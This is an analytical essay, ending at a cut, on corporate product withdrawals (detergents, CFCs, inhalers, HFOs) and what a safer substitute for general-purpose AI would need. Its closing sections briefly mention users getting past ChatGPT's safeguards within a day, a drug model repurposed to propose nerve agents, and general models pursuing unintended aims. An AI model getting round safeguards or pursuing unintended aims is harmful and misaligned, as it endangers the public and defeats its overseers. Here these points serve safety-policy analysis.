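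There are two objections to treating NTA as a refutation of the strong claim. The first is that P&G had its own substitute for most of this period, based on its 1973 zeolite patent application, although it used zeolites reluctantly. The second is that a detergent that might cause cancer would have been hard to sell and easy to sue over. This second objection explains why the restraint lasted, but it doesn't save the claim, because avoiding lawsuits is not the same as profiting from a substitute.

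Detergent enzymes are the case in which companies' restraint ended. Detergent makers added enzymes to break down stains such as egg and blood, and Henkel put them in Persil in 1968. Workers developed severe asthma from breathing the dust during manufacture, and the American public came to fear the detergents themselves. P&G and other American companies suspended production in the United States, although no law required them to and they had no comparable ingredient to offer. Sales at the Danish enzyme maker Novo fell by nearly a third, from $86 million in 1969 to $60 million in 1970.

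European producers kept working on enzymes and made them safer and more effective. When P&G put enzymes back into its American detergents in the mid-1980s, it bought them from Europe, and its competitors followed. By 1987 Novo had 70% of the American market for detergent enzymes. Johnson and Marcus conclude that American producers could not catch up.

This is roughly what the strong claim predicts, since companies without a substitute held back for about fifteen years and then returned to a market that others had taken. But P&G did not simply abandon its earlier caution, because the enzymes of the 1980s were safer than those the companies had given up. Leakage usually means that the harm continues elsewhere, but here the producers who kept making enzymes, in countries without the same public alarm, also learned to reduce the hazard during those years, and they took the profits.

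### Asthma inhalers

CFCs also propelled the medicine out of asthma inhalers. The ozone treaty allowed "essential uses" to continue after the general phaseout, so that patients would not lose their medicine before doctors had an acceptable alternative. The replacement propellants were HFCs, which the drug industry calls hydrofluoroalkanes (HFAs). According to *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols*, 3M launched the first HFA inhaler for albuterol, a standard quick-relief drug, in the United States in 1996. GlaxoSmithKline followed in 2001 and Ivax in 2004.

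CFC inhalers stayed on the American market for twelve years after 3M launched its replacement. They were cheap, and generic versions were available. In October 2006, *The Beat* reported that the new inhalers could cost up to three times as much and that drugstores were beginning to run short of them (Dooley, 2006). Some companies with a substitute had already stopped making CFC inhalers, but others were reluctant to commit to the switch while the cheaper product remained on sale, and they waited for the rule.

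In 2005 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would prohibit CFC albuterol inhalers after 31 December 2008. The ban removed the generic versions, and Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket* notes that it left patients with only branded inhalers. The companies that owned those brands gained an unusually direct regulatory rent, because the rule removed their cheapest competitors.

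*The Impact of the US Food and Drug Administration Chlorofluorocarbon Ban* (Jena, Ho and colleagues, 2015) measured what this cost patients. The sample was nearly 150,000 people, according to *FDA Ban on CFCs in Asthma Inhalers Raised Costs*, from RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, and the results concern privately insured Americans with asthma. Their out-of-pocket spending on albuterol rose by 81%, and they used slightly less of the drug, according to The Hospitalist's *Ban made inhalers ‘expensive,’ ‘unaffordable’*.

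HealthDay's *Chlorofluorocarbon Ban Tied to Sharp Rise in Inhaler Cost* (2015) gives the mean cost per prescription as $13.60 in 2004 and $25 just after the ban. That rise of about 84% is close to the 81%, so the figures are probably what patients paid out of pocket. The full price rose much more. OINDPnews' *JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA* (2015) quotes the editors of the journal that published the study, who said that inhalers had gone from about $13 for a generic to more than $50. Insurers would have paid most of the difference, and they recover such costs through premiums. The editors concluded that the ban clearly benefited the drug companies but that its ecological benefit was unclear.

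Jena and colleagues found no apparent change in hospital admissions, emergency visits or outpatient visits for asthma, according to MDedge's *Albuterol costs soared after CFC inhaler ban*. But their patients all had insurance, and the researchers said the effect on uninsured people needed further study. Uninsured patients faced larger price increases and had more reason to ration their medicine. The higher spending also did not fade quickly. *Trends in Inhaler Prescriptions and Associated Cost in the United States*, a later analysis of Medicare data, still attributes the soaring spending on inhalers to the 2008 ban.

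Primatene Mist, an epinephrine inhaler for mild asthma sold without a prescription in the United States since 1956, left the market in December 2011 under the ozone treaty, before a replacement was ready. Epinephrine was difficult to reformulate because the other ingredients that worked with CFCs tended not to work with HFAs, and the FDA approved a new version only in November 2018, almost seven years later, according to *A Dose-Ranging Study of Epinephrine Hydrofluroalkane Metered-Dose Inhaler (Primatene® MIST)*. This case cannot refute the strong claim, because selling the old inhaler would have been illegal. It does show that a binding rule can keep a product off the market without a substitute, though this harms the customers who relied on it.

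### How much ownership explains

P&G's history with phosphates is the clearest evidence that owning a replacement is not enough to make a firm give up a product. The company had a zeolite builder from 1973 but still sold phosphates in the United States until the 1990s. The inhaler companies are weaker evidence, because Dooley does not say which of them were reluctant to switch or what each owned.

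Ownership does not seem to be necessary either, although none of the cases is perfect. American companies avoided NTA and the foaming cleaning agents even though they had no replacement that they alone could sell, and Japanese companies probably did the same with phosphates. A defender of the strong claim could answer that P&G owned Tide, and it did not matter who made the ingredients as long as shoppers kept buying the brand. This reply has some force, but it changes the claim to require only that the company keep its customers after the hazardous ingredient is gone, whether or not it owns the substitute.

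The revised claim fits the evidence better than the original. A company that sells a finished product can replace one ingredient, buy the new one from a supplier and lose little. DuPont and Olin sold the ingredient itself, so giving it up meant losing the sale unless they had another chemical to offer. Some AI developers may be closer to P&G than to DuPont. If customers would keep paying for a model without one dangerous ability, its developer could withhold that ability without owning a substitute. If customers are paying for the ability itself, the developer would lose the sale unless it had a substitute to offer, as DuPont would have.

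Where restraint lasted without a national law, competitors usually moved together. The German, American and Japanese detergent industries each gave up an ingredient more or less as a group, under public pressure and the threat of legislation or local bans. Collective action prevents leakage much as a rule does, though it is easier in an industry with three or four large companies. It also means we can infer little from one company's restraint about what it would have done alone. Henkel is the main exception, and it had a substitute that some customers preferred.

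The evidence fits the weak form of the claim somewhat better. Henkel, which invested early in replacing phosphates, moved before its European rival Unilever, which did not fully commit to finding a substitute and changed its formulas when legislation required it. But the comparison between Henkel and P&G is evidence against the claim, since the two firms had similar patents and adopted opposite policies.

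These cases cannot show how often owners of substitutes return to a hazardous product. They come from two industries, P&G appears in most of the detergent cases, and several are on record because an economist or historian found them striking. A company that gave up a product and later resumed it without publicity would have left much less evidence. Estimating how often this happens would require a list of withdrawals compiled without knowing how they ended.

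| Withdrawal | Hazard | Owned a replacement? | Binding rule? | Did rivals fill the gap? | Did it last? | Who paid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henkel: phosphates, Germany, 1986 | Algae in lakes and rivers | Yes | Some local bans; industry agreement in 1988 | Possibly, for about two years | Yes | Phosphate producers |
| P&G: phosphates, US, until 1993 | Same | Yes, from 1973 | State bans, about 42% of the population by 1995 | Little; the other big brands had already switched | Not at first; it reversed some changes | Phosphate producers |
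| Japanese makers: phosphates, by 1984 | Same | No sign of sole ownership | Two prefectures only | No; the industry moved together | Yes | Unclear |
| US makers: foaming cleaning agents, 1965 | Foam on rivers | No; suppliers sold the replacement | No, but a threat of one | No; the industry moved together | Yes | Unclear |
| US makers: NTA, early 1970s | Possible cancer risk | Partly; mostly bought-in phosphates | None until New York's in 1986 | No; the industry moved together | Yes | Lakes and rivers, through more phosphate |
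| US makers: enzymes, about 1970 | Asthma in factory workers | No | No | Yes, European producers | No; they returned in the mid-1980s | US enzyme producers |
| Drug companies: CFC albuterol inhalers, US, by 2008 | Ozone loss | Yes, for the HFA brands | Yes, from the end of 2008 | Generic CFC inhalers did until the ban | Yes, under the ban | Patients and insurers |
| Primatene Mist, US, 2011 | Ozone loss | Not until 2018 | Yes | No direct replacement | Yes, under the ban | Patients who bought it |

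## After the phaseout: lost customers, new hazards and the next restriction

DuPont sold CFCs as an ingredient, so leaving the business would be profitable only if its customers bought the replacement from DuPont. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the company expected to lose some of them. Foreign makers of spray cans would switch to propellants without chlorine, as American ones had, some foam makers would leave too, and recycled gas would keep much of the existing equipment running. The remaining customers would buy several new chemicals, each suited to a particular use. Each large producer meant to specialise in certain compounds, which would limit competition. Demand for CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell faster than DuPont had planned for, and many customers did not buy its replacements.

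### Customers who needed no new chemical

The electronics industry at first insisted that it could not do without CFC-113, the solvent it used to clean circuit boards. The American military, the world's largest buyer of electronics, required CFC solvents in its specifications, and chemical companies reported that CFC-113 would be harder to replace than the refrigerants. Then in 1988, according to Falkner, AT&T and a firm called Petroferm announced that a naturally derived cleaner could replace it. Other manufacturers washed their boards with water or changed the soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning.

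Part of the idea for "no-clean" soldering came from Ford's engineers in São Paulo, who had used local plants to make a flux that was less corrosive after heating than the usual pine-based flux (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, 2018). World consumption of CFC-113, DuPont's most profitable CFC, fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992, while the chemical industry was still looking for a replacement to sell. The environmental manager of one large electronics firm told Maxwell and Briscoe that his industry had not waited for DuPont because "we would be better off moving at our own pace".

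Falkner's explanation is that the solvent was a small part of the cost of a circuit board and did not end up in the product, and that electronics firms routinely redesigned their processes and did not depend on their chemical suppliers. They could therefore remove the need for the chemical, whereas a refrigerator maker would have looked for another one.

Aerosol makers in Europe left for a different reason. CFC producers offered them HCFC-22, which would have required few changes to their factories. But Johnson Wax and Talbec chose propellants that did not harm ozone and advertised their cans as "ozone friendly", and their competitors could no longer defend a product that did even a little harm. Within about two years of the treaty, the industry had moved to hydrocarbons such as butane, which cost more to install but less to buy than HCFCs. HCFC-22 did replace CFC-12 in American fast-food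 packaging, but only as a stopgap, because the manufacturers had agreed with environmental groups and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to move on to hydrocarbon foam as soon as they safely could.

DuPont kept its customers in refrigeration and air conditioning, where ties to chemical suppliers were close and change was slow. These industries' use of ozone-depleting substances rose from about 420,000 tonnes in 1985 to over 480,000 in 1990. Before HFC-134a had regulatory approval or was in commercial production, car makers jointly announced that they would adopt it. Andersen and colleagues write that the announcement gave its producers the confidence to invest.

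Even in refrigeration, though, customers could bypass the sellers. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded DKK Scharfenstein, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, to build ten refrigerators that used hydrocarbons as the coolant. The larger German manufacturers campaigned against the design, called Greenfreeze, but adopted it when buyers wanted it. By 1996 about 90% of the German household market used hydrocarbons. This badly hurt Hoechst, the German chemical company, which had invested in HFCs and in 1994 had become the first large producer to stop making CFCs. Hoechst did not go back to CFCs when its substitute lost this market, but by then European law would have prohibited it.

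Greenfreeze made little progress in North America. Falkner blames American safety rules that effectively kept flammable refrigerants out of household machines, the belief that the German models used more energy, and an industry already committed to HFC-134a. Larger commercial cooling systems, a much bigger market than kitchen refrigerators, mostly kept using HCFCs and HFCs worldwide.

### Whether the substitutes paid

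By 2017, according to Andersen and colleagues, only 15% of the applications that once used ozone-depleting substances had switched to fluorinated chemicals. The rest had moved to other technologies, adopted equipment that leaked less and reused its gas, or done without the product. Several of these writers helped run the phaseout and are proud of it, but their figure is not flattering to the chemical industry, and it fits what happened in electronics and aerosols.

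Losing most of their customers did not necessarily reduce the producers' revenue. The replacements were projected to sell for 5 to 10 times the price of the common CFCs, so if the 15% of uses represented 15% of the tonnage, sales would have been 75% to 150% of their former level. An EPA team estimated in 1987 that the new chemicals would cost only 3 to 5 times as much to produce as CFCs. If prices had risen by the same multiples, sales would have been 45% to 75% of the old level. The calculation is crude, because the share of uses may differ from the share of tonnage, and the 15% includes replacements for halons and other chemicals besides CFCs. But it suggests that the producers' business ended up roughly the same size or somewhat smaller, with better margins if the expected lack of competition materialised.

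Maxwell and Briscoe wrote in 1997 that large producers were benefiting from the treaty, although a shrinking market and new rules were making trouble for DuPont. Falkner, by contrast, thinks the industry lost a profitable niche, spent heavily on the change and made the best of it by influencing the rules. Neither gives a profit figure for the substitutes, so it is unsettled whether DuPont earned more from them than it would have earned by selling CFCs without restriction. After 1990, however, the comparison that mattered to the company was between selling substitutes and selling nothing, since the law was closing the CFC market.

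### The windfall tax

While CFCs were still legal, DuPont also stood to profit from their scarcity. To carry out the Montreal treaty, the EPA gave each producer a free quota based on its 1986 output. Shrinking quotas would push up the price, and the producers would keep the difference. Richard Hembra of the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, told a Senate subcommittee that the EPA feared these profits would give producers a reason to delay the substitutes (Hembra 1989, *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*). A company that introduced a good replacement early would lower the price of its own scarce CFCs.

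The earlier models of DuPont's behaviour leave out this hazard of owning both products. A free quota makes each remaining tonne of the old product more attractive to sell, whereas a rule in those models makes the product less attractive.

The EPA considered charging producers a fee or auctioning the quotas, but Hembra warned that the courts might treat either as a tax that the agency had no power to impose. He suggested that Congress act, and it passed a tax later that year. Maxwell and Briscoe place the tax in the clean air law of 1990, but *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*, by the Internal Revenue Service economist Boroshok, dates it to the budget law of 1989, with effect from 1 January 1990. The rate was a base amount multiplied by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential. The base was $1.37 a pound in 1990 and $3.35 in 1993, so in 1993 CFC-12, with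 a potential of 1, was taxed at $3.35 a pound and CFC-115, with a potential of 0.6, at $2.01. The tax raised $757 million that year, almost two-thirds of it from CFC-12. HCFCs and HFCs were not taxed.

Maxwell and Briscoe list the tax among the measures that hurt DuPont. It did hurt DuPont as a seller of CFCs, but it probably helped the company as a seller of substitutes. CFCs had cost between $1.30 and $1.75 a kilogram before the treaty, and by 1993 the tax on CFC-12 was $3.35 a pound, or about $7.40 a kilogram. The tax alone raised the cost of CFC-12 to between five and seven times its old price, near the bottom of the range projected for the substitutes. That made the substitutes easier to sell and removed most of the reason to hold them back.

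### Defending HCFCs

HCFCs were DuPont's quickest replacement for CFCs, and the company planned to use them to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand, if governments allowed it. Some scientists warned as early as 1988 that HCFC-22 might soon become unacceptable, but industry and government officials largely ignored them. Early in 1989 the EPA assured American companies that it would try to protect HCFC-22 in the coming negotiations.

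DuPont had wanted 20 to 30 years to move away from CFCs, and such a long transition needed interim substitutes such as HCFCs. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, DuPont spokesman Dwight Bedsole, who had said that no one discussed money in March 1988, asked members of a House subcommittee in January 1990 to be "sceptical about claims" that other technologies could serve all current uses in the near term. DuPont also argued that even the possibility of a ban would discourage investment in substitutes, so customers would use CFCs for longer and release more chlorine.

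This argument has some merit. HCFC-22 has about 5% of the ozone-depleting potential of CFC-12, so if a ban on HCFCs had kept customers on CFCs for even a few more years, the ozone layer would have been worse off. But the argument assumes that customers could choose only between two products DuPont sold. That was already untrue for aerosols and circuit boards in 1990, and for German refrigerators by 1992. These cases don't contradict Bedsole's statement, because he spoke of the near term and of all uses together.

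Congress was not persuaded, and the 1990 clean air law limited HCFCs and included an eventual ban on HCFC-22, the most widely used substitute at the time. By 1991 DuPont had accepted limits on the most damaging HCFCs, but it insisted that others were still necessary, such as HCFC-123, which had less than 2% of the effect of CFC-12.

DuPont, Elf Atochem of France and the Italian company Montedison expanded their HCFC production while they developed HFCs. ICI instead added no HCFC capacity and tried to convince its customers and the British government that they could go straight to HFCs. Falkner attributes the division among negotiators to these two strategies. In the early 1990s most European governments wanted an early end to HCFCs and the United States defended them, nearly the reverse of their positions on CFCs a few years before. France sided with the United States, in line with its largest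 producer's interests.

The agreements were a compromise between the two positions. In London in 1990 the parties made only a voluntary commitment to end HCFC use by 2040, and by 2020 if possible. In Copenhagen in 1992 they agreed to binding dates, but the American delegation, with French support, won permission to use HCFCs to air-condition large buildings until 2030. In Vienna in 1995 they set 2020 as the final date for industrialised countries but allowed supply for existing equipment to continue for another ten years. Experts advising the parties had found that a 2015 date was technically possible but too expensive, because much of the equipment would still be working.

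Like DuPont, ICI was acting in its own interest, since an early ban on HCFCs would have cost its rivals more than it cost ICI. Environmental campaigns, which had grown much stronger across the continent by then, also shaped the European position. Andersen and colleagues still think the difference in policy mattered, and write that Europe moved faster on HCFCs while a badly designed American quota system encouraged maximum use of them.

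### The critics and DuPont's reply

*Du Pont* (Greenpeace 1997), a hostile position paper on the company's conduct, treats all this as a single strategy in which DuPont denied the problem, delayed the rules, arranged to dominate the market for replacements, and then dumped the old products on poorer countries. It quotes Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme during the negotiations, as saying that the industry supported the treaty because it gave companies the chance to sell "new, more profitable compounds". It also quotes a full-page advertisement of April 1992 in which DuPont promised to stop selling CFCs as soon as possible in the "US and other developed countries".

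DuPont answered criticism of its continued sales by saying that customers and governments had asked for them. The record supports this for the American extension through 1995, which the Clinton administration had requested. Roberts (1994) reported in the trade paper Supermarket News that DuPont could make up to 84 million pounds. The tax on CFC-12 was due to rise to $5.35 a pound in 1995, so the Treasury stood to collect much of any price increase the shortage caused.

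The advertisement promised to stop CFC sales only in places where the law was about to require it. It appeared two months after President George H. W. Bush had announced a faster American phaseout, and it made no such promise for poorer countries, where CFCs would remain legal for years. DuPont's defence is that the treaty deliberately gave those countries more time. Their governments had wanted it, since they had not caused most of the damage and their industries could not yet make the alternatives. If DuPont alone had refused to supply them, other producers would have done so. But with this defence DuPont concedes that its promise went no further than the law, which is the point that matters for judging its restraint.

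"Dominate" is an exaggeration for electronics and aerosols, where the chemical companies lost customers, but it is partly true for refrigeration. At the London meeting, developing countries asked for access to the technology for making substitutes. The parties offered money and promised to help but rejected compulsory licensing, so the chemical companies kept control of their processes. Maxwell and Briscoe name small producers in developing countries as the main losers.

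### From HFCs to HFOs

HFCs were already under suspicion as greenhouse gases in the 1990s, and some car executives doubted that HFC-134a would remain acceptable. The European Union decided to phase it out of new car models from 2011. In February 2006 DuPont announced that it had found alternatives for car air conditioners with about 3% of the warming effect of HFC-134a. These alternatives led to the HFOs.

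Fifteen months later Mack McFarland, the atmospheric scientist who had helped turn DuPont against CFCs, appeared before a House committee as the company's global environmental manager. In *Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*, McFarland (2007) called for a faster phaseout of HCFCs in both rich and poor countries. DuPont had once told Congress that HCFCs were indispensable, but it now had replacements to sell, including refrigerants for refitting HCFC-22 equipment. He also suggested capping HFCs with a high warming effect, measured by the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, and giving special consideration to alternatives with a low warming effect. DuPont was developing such alternatives.

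McFarland also objected when China asked for newer HCFC-22 factories to be eligible for climate credits. Making HCFC-22 produces a by-product, HFC-23, which warms the climate 11,700 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Under the Kyoto climate treaty, factories in developing countries that had been running by 2001 could earn saleable credits for destroying HFC-23, and China wanted newer factories to earn them too. McFarland pointed out that the credits were worth more than the HCFC-22 itself, so companies might build factories just to make HFC-23 and be paid for destroying it. He was right about the incentive, though the newer factories were also DuPont's competitors in a chemical it wanted to see replaced.

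His case for faster action did not depend on his employer. He was one of five scientists, led by Guus Velders of the Netherlands, whose 2007 paper showed how much the Montreal Protocol had protected the climate. Andersen, who was also on the team, and his co-writers say that the paper helped persuade the parties to speed up the HCFC phaseout that year, and that the team's 2009 paper on HFCs prompted the Kigali Amendment of 2016. Many other scientists confirmed the findings.

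In 2015, the year before Kigali, DuPont spun off its fluorochemicals business as Chemours. Chemours and the American manufacturer Honeywell held the main patents on HFO-1234yf, the replacement for HFC-134a in cars. Also in 2015, the EPA used its power over substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals to prohibit HFCs in some products. Two producers of HFC-134a, Mexichem and Arkema, sued, and Honeywell and Chemours joined the case on the EPA's side. In August 2017, in *Mexichem Fluor v. EPA*, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the agency could not order companies that had already changed to HFCs to change again, because HFCs do not deplete ozone.

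This lawsuit distinguishes the effect of owning the replacement from the general interests of the industry better than anything in DuPont's own history. All four companies sold fluorine-based refrigerants and faced the same rule in the same country and year. The companies that held patents on the next product defended the rule, and the others attacked it. Arkema could make HFOs but lacked the right to sell them freely, and it had been fighting Honeywell in court over the patents.

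In December 2020, Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which directs the EPA to cut HFC production and consumption by 85% by 2036, the same reduction that the Kigali Amendment requires of most rich countries. Honeywell, Chemours and environmental groups supported the act.

Chemours was less supportive of some competing replacements. The Intercept (2018), an American investigative news site, described a May 2017 meeting between the company's chief executive, Mark Vergnano, and Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, using records the Sierra Club had obtained from the agency. According to The Intercept, Chemours wanted help promoting HFOs, on which it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars, and holding off more environmentally friendly options. Hydrocarbons, ammonia and carbon dioxide all work as refrigerants in some equipment, and no one can own them. The Intercept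 inferred the company's aims from the records, but its account matches what DuPont told Congress in 1990 about alternatives to HCFCs.

Such preferences can also influence the advice governments receive. Andersen, who co-chaired the treaty's technology panel for years, and his colleagues admit that its foams committee sometimes over-promoted fluorocarbons and that its refrigeration committee was sometimes biased against hydrocarbons. They do not accuse any company of arranging this, and they say the refrigeration committee was also too fond of carbon dioxide for cars.

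### The hazard in HFOs

HFOs break down within days or weeks, so they cause little warming. But they can break down into trifluoroacetic acid (TFA), which is extremely persistent, collects in water and is hard to remove. HFO-1234yf turns almost entirely into TFA, while HFC-134a produces much less per tonne. Replacing HFC-134a with HFO-1234yf to protect the climate therefore increases TFA pollution. Similarly, DuPont introduced GenX to replace a persistent chemical used in making Teflon, and GenX turned out to be persistent too.

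In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting PFAS, the large family of persistent fluorinated chemicals, as a group, under a definition that includes HFO-1234yf. In 2025 the German authorities proposed that the European Union classify TFA as toxic to reproduction. Manufacturers of HFOs oppose treating refrigerants like other PFAS. They say that TFA is harmless at the levels found in the environment and that a ban would send customers back to gases that warm the climate more, or to flammable ones. Their critics reply that TFA accumulates, so by the time it reaches harmful levels no one will be able to reverse them. The dispute is partly about toxicology and partly about whether refrigerants without fluorine can do the job safely in most equipment. The sellers of HCFCs got that second question wrong for kitchen refrigerators.

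DuPont and its successor have now been through this several times:

| Proposed rule | What the company had to sell next | Its position |
|---|---|---|
| US phaseout of CFCs, 1980 | Nothing in development that customers would pay for | Opposed |
| Worldwide limit on CFCs, 1986 | HCFC-22; HFCs at an early stage | Supported |
| US ban on many HCFCs, 1990 | HFCs, not yet in volume | Opposed |
| Faster end to HCFCs, 2007 | HFCs, with HFOs in development | Supported |
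| US limits on HFCs, 2015–2020 | HFOs | Supported |
| European limits on HFOs as PFAS, from 2023 | Nothing newer on the same scale | Opposed |

The table is also consistent with a more favourable explanation, that the company opposes bans only until an adequate alternative exists, as a responsible supplier would. The company's next product and an adequate alternative usually appeared together, so the table cannot separate this explanation from the commercial one. They predict different behaviour where an alternative existed that DuPont or Chemours could not sell. In those cases the evidence, from the 1990 testimony to the meeting with Pruitt, favours the commercial explanation. That evidence is thinner than the rest, though, and in 1990 safety and cost were also real objections to hydrocarbons in many machines.

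Either way, the company supported a rule only as long as the rule led customers to something it could supply. That was enough to keep it from trying to reopen the CFC market. For each further restriction, however, governments had to wait for its next product or act over its opposition, as Congress did with HCFCs in 1990.

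## What a safer substitute for general-purpose AI would have to be

Chemours could support limits on HFCs because it had HFOs to sell. An AI developer that wanted to support limits on general-purpose models would need something to sell in their place. The candidates so far are narrow systems, systems that come with a mathematical proof of safety, and an AI that makes predictions but does not act.

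### Four requirements

A substitute would have to do work that customers now pay a general-purpose model to do. If it did some other job, it would be a new product, and a firm that gave up its general-purpose model would still lose those customers.

It would also have to be made without the hazard. HFC-134a contains no chlorine, so it cannot release any, however a refrigerator is misused. A model that has dangerous knowledge but refuses to share it would not meet this requirement, because a clever user may get round the refusal.

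The profits from the substitute would have to go mainly to the firm that holds back. This requirement comes from the strong claim, but the detergent industry's experience suggests that restraint can sometimes last even when it isn't met. A substitute that fails only this requirement might therefore still be useful.

Finally, the substitute would have to perform nearly as well as the product it replaces, or a rule against that product would not last. Customers who lose a lot by switching will ask for exemptions or buy from a country the rule doesn't cover. Besides these requirements for the product, stable restraint also depends on conditions that apply to the firm and its market.

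HFC-134a did well on all four, although ICI shared the profits and the gas warms the climate. AI is a harder case because it has several hazards. A general-purpose model might help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and it might pursue aims its makers did not intend. A substitute could remove one of these hazards and keep the others.

### Drug design as a narrow business

The best-known narrow system is AlphaFold, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. AlphaFold 2 predicted a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and AlphaFold 3 also predicted how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In 2021 Alphabet, Google's parent company, set up Isomorphic Labs to turn this work into medicines. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains that the company's engine,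 IsoDDE, also estimates how tightly a compound will bind to its target, which helps chemists choose the few candidates worth testing in a laboratory.

The engine appears to be very good in its field. Isomorphic Labs reported in February 2026 that its engine more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of how drugs fit proteins. No outside group had replicated these results, according to The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*.

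Isomorphic has raised much more from investors than it has earned from customers. It raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and another $5 billion that November, when it had not yet tested a medicine in people. Eli Lilly paid $45 million when it signed a research agreement with the company in January 2024, and further payments of up to $1.7 billion depend on results.

Hindustan Times' *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* gives two reasons to doubt that designing molecules will be very profitable. Most drugs that fail in trials bind to their targets well, but the targets turn out not to drive the disease, and better design does not fix that. Much of the money also tends to go to the drug makers that run the trials and sell the pills. Isomorphic may avoid this second problem because it is also developing its own medicines, but as a drug company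 it would have to wait a long time for income.

Isomorphic's engine fails as a substitute for general-purpose AI mainly because it does a different job. It calculates how tightly a molecule binds, which few people were paying a chatbot to do. Alphabet owns much of Isomorphic and also sells Gemini, a general-purpose model, and nothing about the drug business requires it to give up Gemini. Procter & Gamble similarly held a patent on zeolites and went on selling phosphates, though its two products did the same job.

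### The hazards that a narrow system keeps

A drug-design engine can't write a convincing fraudulent email or break into a bank, and it has little scope to pursue aims of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists narrow expertise among the ways to make an AI system less dangerous, along with limits on what it can do and how far ahead it can plan.

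But making a model narrow does not remove the hazards of its domain. Software that predicts which molecules will help the body can usually predict which will harm it. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug-discovery company reported that they had changed a program that normally penalised toxicity so that it rewarded toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of them, and turning a list of molecules into a weapon would take much more work. Still, a narrow model for biology or chemistry is unlikely to be free of biological or chemical hazards.

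Isomorphic's business model, unlike its technology, reduces this danger. The company keeps the engine for its own scientists and earns money from the drugs they design, so it has no commercial reason to let strangers use the engine. A firm that sells access to a model does have such a reason, because it earns more with each new user.

The engine may not stay narrow. Isomorphic Labs (2026) said when it announced the November 2026 investment that it now combines its models with "powerful proprietary agents" that reason about biological systems. An agent here is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. The company did not explain in the announcement how general these agents are, but general-purpose models are good at reading the literature and deciding what to try next.

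### Microsoft's case for domain-specific superintelligence

Microsoft has made the most direct commercial argument for narrow systems. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced a team that would build very capable AI for particular problems (Suleyman 2025, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*). He wrote that no one had given him a reassuring answer about how to control a system that keeps getting smarter than people. He proposed systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy, which he expects to be easier to control.

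His main example is medical diagnosis. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, solved 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as puzzles for its readers, while doctors solved about 20%. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they weren't allowed to look anything up, but the result is still impressive. Customers would pay a lot for medical diagnosis, and many people already ask a general-purpose chatbot their medical questions.

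However, MAI-DxO is a layer of software that directs other companies' language models, not a narrow model itself. It reached its best score using o3, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. The product only diagnoses, but its maker still needs a general-purpose model, with all of that model's other abilities, to run it. If a rule removed the general-purpose model, the medical product would be lost too, unless someone trained a separate model that could match it.

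Suleyman's other examples are clean energy and "an AI companion for everyone", which would help people learn, act and be productive. A companion that broad is hard to tell apart from the general-purpose assistants that Microsoft's rivals sell.

Suleyman also concedes that less safe models may "develop faster and operate more freely", and calls this a collective action problem that companies and governments will have to solve together. This is the leakage problem again, and he does not claim that owning a safer product would solve it. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) treats the announcement as a sign that Microsoft meant to catch up in the race for general AI after renegotiating its agreement with OpenAI. Both readings could be right, since a firm that is behind in one market has good reason to promote another. DuPont did not have this reason, because it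 led the CFC market when it asked for limits on CFCs.

### Systems that come with a proof

Some researchers would rather prove that a powerful system is safe than make it less general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release.

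Their alternative has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or a reliable upper limit on the chance that it does not. For a self-driving car, the world model would cover roads, weather and other drivers, the specification would include rules such as not hitting anyone, and the verifier would check the car's control system against both.

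The guarantee is only as good as the world model, and the paper includes a simple formula for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that the verifier has proved safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the model is wrong once in a thousand steps, the guarantee has about a 90% chance of holding over 100 steps but only a 37% chance over 1,000. A 99% chance over 1,000 steps would require the model to be wrong no more than about once in 100,000 steps. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period and shutting it down, or moving it to a safe backup, if nobody has verified it again by the end.

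Writing the specification can be harder than modelling the world. Engineers routinely write specifications for aircraft controllers and medical devices. The paper's example of a harder case is specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The paper's scale for specifications runs from level 0, no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything that people might want in every situation.

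They expect modest early successes, such as a machine that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in permitted places. These would be useful products, and the DNA synthesiser would reduce a hazard that narrow biology models leave in place. But none of them would replace a general-purpose model, because none does the same work.

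### What a proof costs

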